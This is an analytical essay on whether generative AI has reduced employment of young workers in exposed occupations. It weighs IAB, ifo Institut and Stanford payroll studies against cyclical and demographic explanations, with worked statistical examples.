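The IAB counted only full-time workers, which left out a good deal of exposed office work. If a tax adviser has AI answer routine letters and does not replace a receptionist who worked 20 hours a week, the lost job does not appear in the figures. When full-time staff switch to part-time, the figures record a job loss although no job was lost, so the direction of the overall error is uncertain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results when they added part-time and temporary staff to their American sample. This is mildly reassuring, but part-time work is more common in Germany.

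Freelancers are probably missing from the IAB's figures as well. The IAB refers to *Beschäftigte*, a term that German labour statistics normally use for employees and not for the self-employed. Translators, illustrators and copywriters often work for themselves, and a client who switches to a chatbot stops sending them orders without having to dismiss anyone. These freelancers could have lost a lot of work to AI by 2025 with no change in the IAB's figures.

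A headcount can also miss shorter hours when the contract remains full-time. An employee who no longer gets overtime still counts as one full-time worker, and so does one on short-time work (*Kurzarbeit*), a scheme under which the Federal Employment Agency replaces part of the wages lost when a firm temporarily cuts hours. A headcount does not measure pay either. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base salaries between more and less exposed occupations, but their records exclude bonuses, overtime and commissions, which matter most in the highly exposed, well-paid occupations. Albanesi and colleagues found little sign that exposure affected relative wages in Europe before 2020. These results make it less likely that a headcount misses a large effect on pay, but neither study covers Germany after 2022.

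Changes in the size of birth cohorts are a different problem, because they alter the number of people employed even when nobody's chances of a job have changed. A fall in a cohort's size doesn't affect the gap if both groups of occupations draw on that cohort equally, but occupations recruit at different ages. Suppose that an exposed graduate occupation employs people in their twenties only from the age of 25, while a less exposed trade employs equal numbers above and below that age. If the number of people aged 20 to 24 falls by 10 per cent and the number aged 25 to 29 stays the same, the trade loses 5 per cent of its workers in their twenties and the graduate occupation loses none, which produces a gap of 5 percentage points that has nothing to do with AI. If the 10 per cent fall is among people aged 25 to 29 instead, the graduate occupation loses 10 per cent and the trade 5 per cent, so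 the gap is −5 points.

A similar effect can occur among older workers. Germany's baby boomers have reached their sixties, and roofers are less likely than tax advisers to work until 64. Early retirement would therefore shrink the less exposed group more and widen the gap for ages 40 to 64. Researchers can correct for much of this by dividing the number of workers by the number of people of the same age. The IAB's published gaps use growth in the number of workers, so they still include any cohort effects that do not cancel out.

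These omissions matter less for established employees than for freelancers or people looking for a first job. The data cover a 45-year-old bookkeeper with a full-time job, for example, so if her employer had replaced her with AI and she had not found similar work, the figures would include the loss.

### How large a loss the figures could hide

For workers aged 30 and over, the main uncertainty is how much faster exposed occupations would have grown than others without AI. Suppose that AI had eliminated 5 per cent of the full-time jobs held by people in their thirties in exposed occupations and had no effect elsewhere. These occupations still ended up almost 6 points ahead, so without AI they would have had to outgrow the rest by almost 11 points in three years. The European trend of the 2010s accounts for perhaps 2 or 3 of those points. Job losses in industry and early retirement could add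 a few more, but a lead of 11 points would be large.

Other causes could much more easily have offset a loss of 1 or 2 per cent, so the figures cannot rule one out. They also cannot establish that AI created jobs for these workers, because the same causes could have produced the whole positive gap. At most, the comparison shows that AI very probably did not displace full-time employees aged 30 to 64 from Germany's exposed occupations on a large scale between 2022 and 2025.

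## Young workers, AI and the weak economy

Among workers aged 20 to 29, the employment gap of −1.2 percentage points is small enough that Germany's weak economy could explain all of it. The weak economy could also have hidden a larger effect of AI if it eliminated more young people's jobs in occupations less exposed to AI. IAB therefore examined both the AI exposure of young workers' occupations and their dependence on declining sectors, and concluded that the economy had mattered more than AI.

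*KI und Berufseinstieg*, a November 2026 article for IT managers in *manage it*, gives the growth rates behind the gap. Full-time employment at these ages fell by 3.8 per cent in highly exposed occupations and by 2.6 per cent in less exposed ones, so it fell even where AI can do little. If employment in the highly exposed occupations would also have fallen by 2.6 per cent without AI, then AI explains at most 1.2 points of the 3.8 per cent fall, or just under a third. This share depends heavily on the assumption of parallel trends, and it would be larger if employment in the highly exposed occupations would have developed better than in the rest without AI.

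### The raw gap and the estimated link

IAB found that employment at ages 20 to 29 fell by 4.2 per cent between 2022 and 2025 in occupations tied to weakening sectors. It fell by almost as much, 3.8 per cent, in occupations highly exposed to AI. The 1.2-point gap is not comparable with these figures because it is the difference between two declines, so it does not show that the economy mattered three and a half times as much as AI.

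The 1.2 points should be compared with the gap between occupations tied to weakening sectors and all others. Suppose that half of young workers are in occupations tied to weakening sectors, and that employment in the whole age group fell by 3.2 per cent, midway between 2.6 and 3.8. The other half would then have lost 2.2 per cent, against 4.2 per cent in the occupations tied to weakening sectors, a gap of 2 points. That is more than 1.2 points but hardly enough to call AI's role subordinate, so the case for the economy as the main cause has to rest on the estimated links.

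A raw gap compares all highly exposed occupations with all less exposed ones, whatever else distinguishes them. An estimated link compares occupations that are alike in some other respect, such as their dependence on weak sectors. In its press release IAB gives the results without the model behind them, but economists usually estimate such links with a regression of this kind:

employment growth = a + b × AI exposure + c × dependence on weak sectors + remainder

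Each occupation has a value for growth, exposure and dependence. The researcher chooses the values of a, b and c that give the smallest sum of squared remainders. The AI link, b, is the difference in employment growth associated with each extra unit of exposure, among occupations that depend equally on weak sectors. The link with the weak economy, c, is the difference associated with each extra unit of dependence, among equally exposed occupations.

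The table shows how far b can differ from the raw gap. The totals in the last column are published figures, but the split between sectors is invented.

| Employment at ages 20 to 29 | Weakening sectors | Other sectors | All sectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly exposed occupations | −5.4% (60% of workers) | −1.4% (40% of workers) | −3.8% |
| Less exposed occupations | −5.0% (40% of workers) | −1.0% (60% of workers) | −2.6% |

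Within each type of sector, the exposed occupations did only 0.4 points worse. The other 0.8 points of the raw gap arise because a larger share of their workers is in weakening sectors. If that share were only 20 per cent, the exposed occupations would have to have lost 7 per cent in weakening sectors and 3 per cent elsewhere to reach the same total of −3.8 per cent. They would then have done 2 points worse within each type of sector, and the raw gap of 1.2 points would understate the link.

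Either case could apply to Germany. Industry's troubles reduce employment in the less exposed group, which hides part of any AI effect. But IT firms and consultancies, whose staff are highly exposed, have also struggled. IAB called the link "slightly" negative, so it evidently stayed negative after accounting for the economy. IAB published no coefficient, so the link could be larger or smaller than 1.2 points. The release presents both links side by side, which suggests that the institute estimated them in one model but doesn't confirm it.

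### What an insignificant link leaves open

The AI link for young workers is not statistically significant. A confidence interval, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, helps show what this means. If researchers carried out 100 surveys in the same way and calculated the usual 95 per cent interval for each, on average 95 of those intervals would contain the true value, according to the workplace brief by Friedrich and Kagerl (IAB, 2026). Chance plays a part even when researchers count every employee in the country, because the number of occupations is limited and the closure of one large employer can move the figure for a small occupation.

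Suppose that the estimated AI link is −1.0 points and its standard error, a measure of how much such estimates vary by chance, is 0.8 points. The 95 per cent interval extends about two standard errors either way:

−1.0 ± 1.96 × 0.8 = −2.6 to +0.6

This interval includes zero, so the link is not statistically significant. But a loss of 2 points fits the data as well as no loss, because both are equally far from the estimate of −1.0. Only losses of more than about 2.6 points, or gains of more than 0.6, fit the data poorly.

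If the estimate were instead −0.1 points with a standard error of 0.1, the interval would run from −0.3 to +0.1. This result would also be insignificant, but it would be evidence that AI had made almost no difference, because the interval excludes a loss of even half a point. A press release would describe both results in the same words. IAB gave no interval in its release, so readers can't tell from it whether the result is closer to the wide interval or the narrow one, which would be more reassuring.

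IAB described the link with the weak economy as clear, but one clear link and one insignificant link do not by themselves show that the clear one is larger. Suppose the link with the economy is −2.0 points, also with a standard error of 0.8. Its interval runs from −3.6 to −0.4 and excludes zero. Yet it differs from the AI link by only 1 point, and if their errors are independent, the interval for that difference runs from about −1.2 to +3.2. The data would not establish that the economy mattered more. IAB does say that the AI link is small in relation to the economy, so it presumably compared their sizes as well as their significance. But such a comparison also depends on the units, because a step from low to high AI exposure has no natural equivalent in dependence on weak sectors, and a researcher has to choose one.

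### The government's answer to the Greens

As heise online's *Federal Government* reported in February 2026, the German government told the Green parliamentary group that there was so far no empirical evidence that AI was systematically making it harder to start a career. The Labour Ministry, which was responsible for the reply, cited IAB analyses similar to the American ones. The IAB analyses had found no significant decline among young employees attributable to language models such as ChatGPT.

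The ministry attributed young people's difficulties to economic stagnation, which it said had reduced the supply of jobs in almost all areas. heise online summarised this as a cyclical slump, not structural displacement by algorithms. The IAB's result cannot rule out such displacement, because the lack of a significant AI effect is compatible with a slump alone and also with a slump plus an AI effect too small or too recent to detect.

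The ministry also pointed out that unemployment among people under 30 had risen somewhat more than average in engineering and computer science, and attributed this to these fields' sensitivity to the business cycle. That is plausible, since companies short of money postpone software projects and new products. But the same rise would be expected if AI were taking over the programming tasks that firms used to give to beginners. If young computer scientists did about as badly in earlier downturns, before chatbots could write code, the business cycle is probably enough to explain the rise.

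The age pattern also does not show whether AI or the weak economy is the cause. Employers tend to cut hiring first, whether they expect fewer orders or more help from AI, and this hurts young people first. IAB found that young workers are especially vulnerable to economic weakness, so a recession would normally reduce their employment.

The government's reply contains some evidence against an early collapse in entry-level work. In 2024 a record 79 per cent of apprentices stayed with the firm that had trained them, and almost four fifths of all former trainees moved into regular employment with practically no interruption. But apprentices who finished in 2024 had already been with their employers for years, and the retention figure does not account for training places that firms no longer offered. It also covers all occupations together, so retention could still have declined in those exposed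 to AI.

### A link that grows from year to year

In October IAB again found no significant AI link, but said the link had strengthened over time. Several results in the same direction provide some information even when none of them is significant. For example, if the estimated link were −0.2 points in 2023, −0.6 in 2024 and −1.0 in 2025, each with an interval of 1.6 points on either side, all three intervals would include zero. If AI had no effect and chance moved the link up or down each year with equal odds, it would still move down three years running one time in eight.

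A one-in-eight probability of a chance result is weak evidence, and the true probability is probably higher because the effects of chance events in the labour market tend to last. An industry that loses a large customer in 2023 may also shed young staff in 2024 and 2025. Each annual figure measures the change since 2022, so it includes all the earlier losses. The three figures also cover the same employees, so they are not independent. Data from a different source would be stronger evidence, and the ifo Institut provided some in November with its indicator of entry-level employment.

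The timing doesn't distinguish AI from the economy either, because the link with the weak economy grew over the same years. A recovery should make the two easier to tell apart. IAB (2026) expects output to grow by 0.8 per cent in 2026 after years of recession, thanks to government spending. If the link with weak sectors then fades while the AI link keeps growing, the case that AI is responsible will be considerably stronger. However, the institute also expects employment to fall by an average of 90,000 people in 2026 and the pool of potential workers to shrink for the first time, by 40,000. Young people could therefore still face a poor labour market after output starts to rise, which would make the comparison harder to interpret.

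### When AI and weak business go together

A regression can separate the effects of AI and the weak economy only to the extent that they occur separately. This requires some exposed occupations in healthy sectors and some less exposed occupations in weak ones. If every exposed occupation were in a weak sector and every other occupation in a healthy one, it would be impossible to tell how much of the decline was due to AI and how much to the economy.

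Partial overlap makes the estimates less precise. If r is the correlation between exposure and dependence on weak sectors, the standard error of each link is larger than it would be without overlap by a factor of

1 ÷ √(1 − r²)

A correlation of 0.5 multiplies the standard error by 1.15, which makes little difference. A correlation of 0.8 multiplies it by 1.67, so a standard error of 0.8 points becomes 1.3. An AI link of −2.0 points would be significant with the smaller error but not with the larger one. Overlap can therefore make a real effect of AI look insignificant. But it reduces the precision of the estimated link with the economy just as much, and IAB still found that link clear. Either the overlap was moderate or the economy's effect was strong enough to be detected despite it.

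In software development, the overlap is nearly complete. By 2025 vacancies in knowledge and technical occupations had fallen more than in other occupations. IWH interpreted the growing number of programmers looking for work as a sign of weaker demand for labour, but left open whether AI or the economy was the cause.

Programmers are highly exposed to AI, and many of their customers have been cutting costs. No group within the occupation faced AI without the slump, so more figures of the same kind would not separate the two effects. The supply of workers may also have changed. According to heise online, young people who chose IT because of its excellent prospects found fewer entry-level vacancies than had been forecast when they began. If those forecasts also drew more people into IT, the number of job seekers could have risen even with steady demand.

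Another difficulty is that researchers who define weak sectors by falling employment may count an effect of AI as an effect of the economy. For example, if translation agencies' customers switch to chatbots, the whole sector shrinks, and a regression that controls for sector weakness removes the job losses that AI caused. This problem is smaller if the definition uses output across broad sectors, because a single service exposed to AI then has little weight. In its release, IAB calls the sectors "economically weakening" (*wirtschaftlich schwächelnd*) but does not say how it measured this.

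Weak business can also lead a firm to adopt AI. A machine builder with too few orders stops replacing the juniors who leave its purchasing department and gives the remaining buyers a chatbot to help them cope with the work. The firm would have kept hiring if there had been no slump, and it might have had to replace at least some of those who left if it had no chatbot. Suppose that, out of 100 junior posts, weak orders alone would eliminate 4 and AI alone would eliminate 1, but the two together eliminate 9. The separate effects add up to 5. The other 4 posts disappear only because both causes are present, and any rule for dividing them between the two is arbitrary. A simple regression with one coefficient for AI and one for the economy attributes these 4 to whichever gives the best fit. Researchers can look for such cases by estimating whether the link between AI and junior job losses is stronger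 in weak sectors than in healthy ones.

The slump may also have delayed the adoption of AI. New software costs money, and a firm at risk of failing may have no staff to spare for introducing it. If so, firms in the weakest sectors would have used AI least, and the recession would have postponed some of AI's effect on young workers past 2025.

Comparing occupations within the same firm does not fully remove the influence of weak business either. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used this method for the United States and, in the November 2025 version of their paper, found a 16 per cent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25. But the method removes the effect of lost orders only if it is the same for all occupations in the firm. If a manufacturer responds to a recession by freezing hiring in marketing while keeping its assembly line fully staffed, the effect of the recession on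 marketing jobs will still look like an effect of AI.

Another American study ranked the influences in the same order as the IAB. *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, divides the worsening position of young workers between April 2023 and December 2025 among five factors. The general decline in job openings accounted for the largest share. Demand for AI-related jobs accounted for a smaller but meaningful share, particularly among new college graduates. Openings for AI-related jobs differ from AI exposure, however, because they reflect what employers want from applicants more than which tasks AI could take over. The agreement with the IAB is therefore only loose, and it could be a coincidence, since the two countries' economies performed very differently in these years.

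Even if the effects of AI could be perfectly separated from those of the business cycle, they would still be mixed up with other causes. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* lists several ways in which exposed occupations may differ from others, including over-hiring during the pandemic, suitability for remote work and the effect of tariffs. The over-hiring matters for the German figures because they start in 2022. If software firms and online retailers took on too many beginners in 2021 and 2022, they would have hired fewer afterwards even without AI. IAB attributes the poor labour market since 2022 to both the business cycle and a "transformation crisis", in which industries have to change what they make and how. Jobs lost in a cyclical slump usually return when orders recover, but a young toolmaker whose employer has stopped building combustion engines will not get his job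 back in the next upswing, even though AI did not cause the loss.

### The warning signs in manufacturing and non-academic occupations

IAB found a "possible" warning sign among young workers in manufacturing and in non-academic occupations, whereas the public debate had been about graduates. The finding is also surprising because non-academic occupations are on average less exposed to AI than academic ones.

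The lower average exposure is less puzzling because the link concerns differences within the non-academic occupations. A trained office clerk, for example, is far more exposed than a roofer, though neither has a degree. Such a clerk might also be more at risk than a graduate with the same exposure score because, according to IWH, AI can more easily replace simple and standardised tasks, while it often complements complex ones. But IWH also cites research by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond in which AI raised the productivity of less experienced workers most. An employer could respond by hiring more beginners, since they become useful sooner, or by managing with fewer of them.

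The comparison within non-academic occupations may even be fairer than the comparison across all occupations. Academic occupations are more exposed, and their employment had been growing since long before ChatGPT, so combining all occupations can hide losses elsewhere. Suppose that young people's employment fell by 1 per cent in every academic occupation, while among non-academic occupations it fell by 5 per cent in the highly exposed ones and by 3 per cent in the rest. If three quarters of workers in the highly exposed group have academic occupations, but only a quarter in the less exposed group, employment falls by 2.0 per cent in the highly exposed group and by 2.5 per cent in the less exposed one. The highly exposed group does better overall, although exposure made no difference in academic occupations and went with a loss 2 points larger in the others. Something like this could explain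 how the IAB found a weak link overall and a more worrying one for non-academic occupations. But it need not have happened, since comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates made the decline smaller in the American payroll data.

The usual objection to subgroup results is that researchers who look at enough groups will find something in one of them. If AI had no effect anywhere and a researcher tested ten separate groups at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one significant link would be

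1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

IAB does not say in its release how many groups Arntz and her colleagues examined, or whether the links in these two were statistically significant. Smaller groups also give less precise estimates, and the estimates that stand out tend to be exaggerated by chance. Finding the pattern in both groups is some reassurance, but the groups overlap. Many young people in manufacturing, such as industrial clerks and technicians, have non-academic occupations and so count in both results.

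Manufacturing poses a further problem because the weak economy has done much of its damage there. A car supplier that needs to save money often starts with administration, since it can postpone a new purchasing system more easily than a delivery to its customers. It then hires fewer young office staff, who are exposed to AI, so the negative link appears even if nobody at the firm uses a chatbot. According to IAB's workplace brief, a firm may use generative AI in its offices while the technology hardly matters yet in production or logistics. If generative AI explains the link, the losses should be steepest in the offices of firms that have adopted it. An equally steep decline in the offices of firms without AI would point to cost-cutting.

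The warning sign is therefore most useful as a prediction to test against figures for 2026, because the researchers already had the data showing the pattern when they picked out these two areas. If higher exposure again goes with falling employment among young people in non-academic occupations, including outside manufacturing, it will be hard to explain by chance or the crisis in industry.

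## Entry-level employment in the ifo and Stanford studies

Employers who need fewer people usually stop hiring before they dismiss anyone. A hiring freeze requires no severance pay, keeps trained staff, and is easy to reverse if new software disappoints. It hurts people who do not yet have a job in the occupation, most of whom are young. Two 2026 studies, one by the ifo Institut in Munich and one by Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford University, looked closely at this group. Both found much larger declines among young workers in exposed occupations than the IAB did, although neither found a broad loss of jobs.

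### How a hiring freeze spreads through an occupation

The number of people employed in an occupation is a stock, and hirings and departures are the flows that change it:

employment at the end of the year = employment at the start + people hired − people who left

People also enter and leave an age group as they get older. Suppose an occupation employs 1,000 people of each age from 20 to 59, or 40,000 in all. Each year 1,000 people start at 20 and 1,000 retire at 60, so the total stays the same. Then employers cut hiring by a fifth, to 800 a year, and dismiss nobody.

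| Years after the cut | Hirings per year | Ages 20 to 24 | Ages 20 to 29 | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| 1 | 800 (−20%) | 4,800 (−4%) | 9,800 (−2%) | 39,800 (−0.5%) |
| 3 | 800 (−20%) | 4,400 (−12%) | 9,400 (−6%) | 39,400 (−1.5%) |
| 5 | 800 (−20%) | 4,000 (−20%) | 9,000 (−10%) | 39,000 (−2.5%) |

After three years the occupation has lost 600 workers. This is 1.5 per cent of its workforce, a loss that a researcher could easily attribute to retirements or a poor year for orders, but it is 12 per cent of the workers aged 20 to 24. Hiring figures show the whole cut in the first year, so they give an earlier warning than any headcount.

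The width of an age group affects how many of its members could have been affected. Over three years, three of the five birth years in a group aged 20 to 24 are replaced by new ones. In a group aged 20 to 29, only three of the ten are new, and many people in the other seven had their jobs before ChatGPT existed. The Stanford study follows a group aged 22 to 25, which covers four birth years, for more than three and a half years, so almost everyone in it at the end was too young to belong to it at the start. Employment in that group therefore roughly measures how many new people were hired.

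People enter real occupations at more varied ages than they enter the invented one. Graduates may start at 24 or 27, and some people change occupation at 40, so the loss is spread over more ages and is smaller among the youngest. The table would look the same if employers had cut hiring because they had too few orders.

### The ifo indicator

On 9 November 2026, four weeks after the IAB study, the ifo Institut published what it calls an early indicator of AI's effects on the labour market. The indicator relates employment and hiring by age in 140 German occupations to each occupation's exposure to AI. The institute's president, Clemens Fuest, wrote the study with the economist Oliver Falck and other colleagues.

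The main result is that the number of full-time workers aged 20 to 24 in the most exposed occupations has fallen by 14 per cent since 2022. Knauth (2026) reports in *Ersetzbar am Arbeitsplatz* ("Replaceable at work"), an article based on dpa's coverage, that it fell from about 279,000 to 239,000. Across all ages, employment grew by 1.8 per cent in the exposed occupations and fell by 6.4 per cent in unexposed ones. If the figures for the young and for all ages refer to the same exposed occupations, workers aged 25 and over must have gained more than the 40,000 jobs that the youngest lost.

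Data entry and word processing are the most exposed occupations, followed by software developers, accountants, database and network technicians, and writers and journalists. Crafts and other manual work are the least exposed. Managing directors and board members also score high because AI could do a considerable part of their work much faster, though few people expect it to replace them. The rating therefore seems to measure time saved, much as the score of Eloundou and colleagues does. Knauth describes it as a measure of how far AI can replace human work, but "replaceable" is too strong a word for a high value.

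The 14 per cent is a change in the number of people, so it includes everything that happened to young workers in these occupations, the weak economy among other things. If young people's employment in the occupations that are not exposed had fallen by 6.4 per cent, like employment of all ages there, the comparison would be

(239 ÷ 279) ÷ (1 − 0.064) = 0.857 ÷ 0.936 = 0.92

and young people's employment in the exposed occupations would be about 8 per cent lower than if it had kept pace. That would still be a large shortfall, but not much more than half of the 14 per cent.

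The age group has probably shrunk too. Births in Germany fell around the turn of the century, so the people who have turned 20 since 2022 come from smaller cohorts than those who have turned 25, although immigration has made up for some of the difference. If the population aged 20 to 24 shrank by 5 per cent, a 14 per cent fall in the number working full-time in exposed occupations would mean that the share doing so fell by about 10 per cent. Young people who stay at university longer also lower the count for a few years, even if they later find the jobs they wanted.

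The institute has since published evidence that AI is only one of several causes. For *Jeder dritte Personalverantwortliche stellt aktuell keine Berufseinsteigenden mehr ein* (2026), released on 1 December, ifo Institut and the job platform Stepstone analysed answers from human resources managers. Of these managers, 29 per cent said they were not currently hiring any career entrants. Only 4 per cent of that group, or little more than 1 per cent of all the managers, gave AI and automation as a reason. Christina Langer, an economist who works for both organisations, concluded that AI alone cannot explain the difficulties of starting a career.

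The 4 per cent figure probably understates AI's role. A software company that takes on five beginners instead of twenty is still hiring entrants, so it is not among the 29 per cent. A manager whose existing team is coping may answer that the firm does not need more staff, without considering whether chatbots are the reason. The figures are also shares of managers rather than jobs, and one manager may decide on two vacancies a year and another on two hundred. Even if the true share were five times as high, four out of five managers who had stopped hiring entrants would have done so for other reasons, which is consistent with the IAB's view that the economy has mattered more than AI.

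### A strong effect or a small one

The ifo Institut wrote in the title of its press release that AI has a "strong effect" (*starke Wirkung*) on entrants' job prospects, whereas the IAB had described a slightly negative but statistically insignificant link. Much of the apparent contradiction comes from differences in the age groups studied and in what each institute counted.

The IAB's figures imply a 3.8 per cent fall in full-time employment at ages 20 to 29 in the highly exposed occupations. If both institutes classed the same occupations as exposed, and a third of the workers in their twenties there were under 25, the 279,000 workers aged 20 to 24 would have belonged to a group of 837,000. A 3.8 per cent fall in that group is a loss of about 32,000 jobs. Since workers aged 20 to 24 lost 40,000, those aged 25 to 29 must have gained about 8,000, an increase of 1.5 per cent. If workers under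 25 were only a quarter of the group, employment at 25 to 29 would have been almost unchanged. Both results can be correct in either case, with all or nearly all of the decline among people under 25.

People with master's degrees usually start work in their mid or late twenties, so this pattern is evidence against the common view that AI has shut them out of first jobs. Full-time workers aged 21 or 22 have more often trained through an apprenticeship. A decline confined to these younger workers fits the IAB's possible warning sign in non-academic occupations. It would also fit a trend towards longer education, in which case employment at ages 25 to 29 should rise further in the next few years.

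The two institutes also gave different kinds of figures. The IAB's gap of 1.2 percentage points excludes any decline common to all occupations, while the 14 per cent is a raw decline that includes it. The IAB also took the weak economy into account before it called AI's role subordinate. A raw decline will nearly always look larger than an adjusted estimate, even when both come from the same records.

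The 14 per cent figure refers to the "most exposed" occupations. The IAB may have included less exposed occupations in its group, which could add to the contrast.

The ifo Institut is more careful in the text of its press release than in the title, writing that the indicator *suggests* (*deutet darauf hin*) that AI is changing the labour market, above all for young people looking for work. The English summary of the underlying paper, *AI and the Labor Market* (2026), uses the same verb. Falck called the loss of jobs among entrants an early warning sign. The figures are good evidence that the youngest full-time workers have become much scarcer in exposed occupations. They are weaker evidence that AI has had a strong effect, because the 14 per cent also includes the effects of the recession and of changes in the number of young people.

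### The American payroll data

The Stanford study uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. The records cover millions of workers and show who is employed each month, in which occupation and at what age. A revision published on 12 August 2026 extends the data to June 2026. The accompanying summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), puts the shortfall of young workers in highly exposed occupations at 19 per cent.

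This figure follows from the 11 per cent fall in the exposed occupations and the 10 per cent growth in the others. For every 100 young workers in November 2022, the exposed occupations had 89 in June 2026, but they would have had 110 if they had kept pace, so the ratio is

0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81

which is 19 per cent below the level they would have reached. The gap of 21 percentage points describes the same 21 missing workers as a share of 100 instead of 110. The 21 points are the right figure to set beside the IAB's 1.2 points, because the IAB also subtracted one growth rate from the other. Only 11 of the 21 missing workers correspond to an actual fall in employment. The other 10 stand for jobs that the exposed occupations would have added if they had grown like the rest.

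With data up to July 2025, the shortfall had been 15 per cent. It therefore grew by 15 points in the first 32 months, a little under half a point a month, and by 4 points in the next 11, a little over a third of a point a month. Rounding makes these rates imprecise, but the shortfall does not seem to have grown faster in the second period, even though AI models improved a great deal during it. Employers may need time to reorganise work around a better model, or something besides AI may have driven part of the earlier growth. The 16 per cent in the paper's November 2025 version is not comparable with these figures, because it came from a comparison within firms.

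As KOF also notes in its Swiss study, job cuts in exposed occupations can lead to job growth in less exposed ones, which widens the gap. The American figures give an idea of how much this would matter. Total employment at ages 22 to 25 fell by about 2 per cent. Suppose that all the young people who failed to get into exposed occupations found work elsewhere, and that without AI both groups of occupations would have shrunk by that 2 per cent. Employment in the exposed occupations would then be

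0.89 ÷ 0.98 = 0.91

or 9 per cent lower than without AI. The 19 per cent would be about twice the real loss to these occupations, and AI would have left no young person without a job. It might still have cost some of them a good deal, since a graduate who trained as an accountant and works in a shop has a job but not the one she prepared for.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the American decline mainly to reduced hiring, because departures fell too. Fewer departures meant fewer openings for beginners, but this can explain at most part of the fall in hiring. If hiring had fallen only as much as departures, the number of young workers in the exposed occupations would have held steady. Instead, it fell by 11 per cent.

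The declines were concentrated in occupations where AI mostly automates tasks, while employment was flat or rising where it mostly complements workers, especially among the more experienced. This difference is among the better evidence that AI is involved, because a general slump in office hiring would not obviously affect the two kinds of occupation differently. But they may differ in other ways. If employers had hired too many programmers and customer service staff during the pandemic, for instance, a later correction would fall mostly on occupations where AI now automates many tasks.

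In the 2026 revision, the economists added a possible reason why beginners would suffer more than older colleagues. They distinguish codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, from tacit knowledge, which comes from practice and from watching others. A newly qualified tax accountant has learned rules that a language model can also learn from textbooks, while a colleague with twenty years in the job also knows which client's figures to doubt. Young people's employment fell in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, while experienced workers' employment rose in those that rely more on tacit knowledge. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this consistent with their explanation. They looked at occupations as a whole, so they did not observe whether any particular employer had given a beginner's tasks to a machine.

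The gap remained when the economists left out technology firms and computer occupations, so the software industry's troubles cannot account for all of it. It also remained when they allowed for remote work and for how strongly higher interest rates affected different employers, when they included firms that had entered or left the sample, and when they used other measures of exposure. Interest rates are an important alternative explanation because they rose steeply in the months around the release of ChatGPT and made it more expensive for firms to expand. But the gap kept widening well after rates had peaked, which is hard to explain by borrowing costs alone.

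### Doubts about the size of the American gap

Brynjolfsson and colleagues present these results as descriptive patterns and list reasons for caution. Two of these also arise in the comparison between occupations. The gap becomes much smaller when they control for education, and exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged before generative AI was widely used.

ADP's customers are also not a random selection of American employers, and the employment gaps in the part of its records that the economists analyse are larger than in national surveys. The difference is concentrated in education, health care and public administration. Part of it reflects recent changes in how the US Census Bureau weights answers to its American Community Survey, a large annual survey of households, so the national surveys are not perfectly consistent over time. The 19 per cent shortfall of young Americans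 in exposed occupations is still a figure for the sample, and the national figure is probably lower.

The revision also weakened one of the study's strongest arguments, the comparison of occupations within the same firm. After the economists improved their data processing, the estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring still pointed in the same direction but depended more on how the model was set up. The raw patterns hardly changed. Tucker (2026) at the Census Bureau found broadly similar patterns by age and industry in government records, which gives the raw patterns some support. But this is only an indirect check on a result about occupations, because an industry employs people in many occupations.

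By contrast, Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment Among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in unemployment among recent American graduates in June, July and August 2026 compared with earlier summers. Their unemployment also did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young workers without a degree. The data came from the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official US unemployment rate. Summer is a good time to look for an effect because many graduates are then searching for their first job, and 2026 may be the first year in which enough workplaces used AI for one to appear.

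Unemployment figures usually leave out people who would like a job but have given up looking. Wu therefore added those who said they wanted one. This raised the rate for recent graduates by nearly 2 percentage points, but Wu again found no significant increase in 2026. There was some sign that unemployment was higher in occupations where people can work remotely.

Both American results can be true, because one measures employment in exposed occupations and the other measures unemployment among graduates. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now manages a restaurant is missing from an exposed occupation but is not unemployed. Young people's employment in less exposed occupations grew by 10 per cent, which suggests that many have taken jobs there instead. Wu's sample is also much smaller than ADP's and covers graduates of all fields, so it could miss a problem confined to a few occupations.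 But the result is still evidence against a collapse of entry-level work that left large numbers of graduates without any job, since that should have shown up in the summer of 2026.

The Stanford economists have become more cautious as the gap they measure has grown. In the abstract of the 2025 version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues said their evidence was "consistent with the hypothesis" that AI was beginning to have a significant and disproportionate impact on entry-level workers. In August 2026 they described their results as "early, descriptive indicators" and stated that these were not causal estimates. They now update the main results every month on a public website, which will make it harder for anyone, including themselves, to choose a convenient end date.

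### Why the American gap is larger

The table shows the change in employment among young workers, except for one figure that covers all ages.

| | IAB | ifo Institut | Brynjolfsson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Germany | Germany | United States |
| Ages | 20 to 29 | 20 to 24 | 22 to 25 |
| Period | 2022 to 2025 | since 2022 | November 2022 to June 2026 |
| Workers counted | full-time | full-time, 140 occupations | payrolls of ADP customers |
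| Exposed group | highly exposed occupations | most exposed occupations | two most exposed fifths |
| Change in exposed group | −3.8% | −14% | −11% |
| Change in comparison group | −2.6% | −6.4% (all ages) | +10% |

Young Germans have not obviously done better in exposed occupations than young Americans. At similar ages the German decline is, if anything, steeper. The two countries differ more in the less exposed occupations used for comparison. The IAB's gap of 1.2 points is almost 20 points smaller than the American gap of 21, and the exposed occupations account for about 7 points of that difference and the less exposed ones for almost 13. If young people's employment in Germany's less exposed occupations had grown by 10 per cent, as it did in the United States, the IAB would have found a gap of almost 14 points even if employment in the exposed occupations had been the same.

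The different age groups explain part of the rest. In the invented occupation, a cut in hiring reduced employment twice as much at ages 20 to 24 as at 20 to 29. The longer American period matters less, since the American shortfall had already reached 15 per cent by July 2025, before the German figures end. To measure what remains, somebody would have to calculate the German gap for ages 22 to 25 with the American cut-off.

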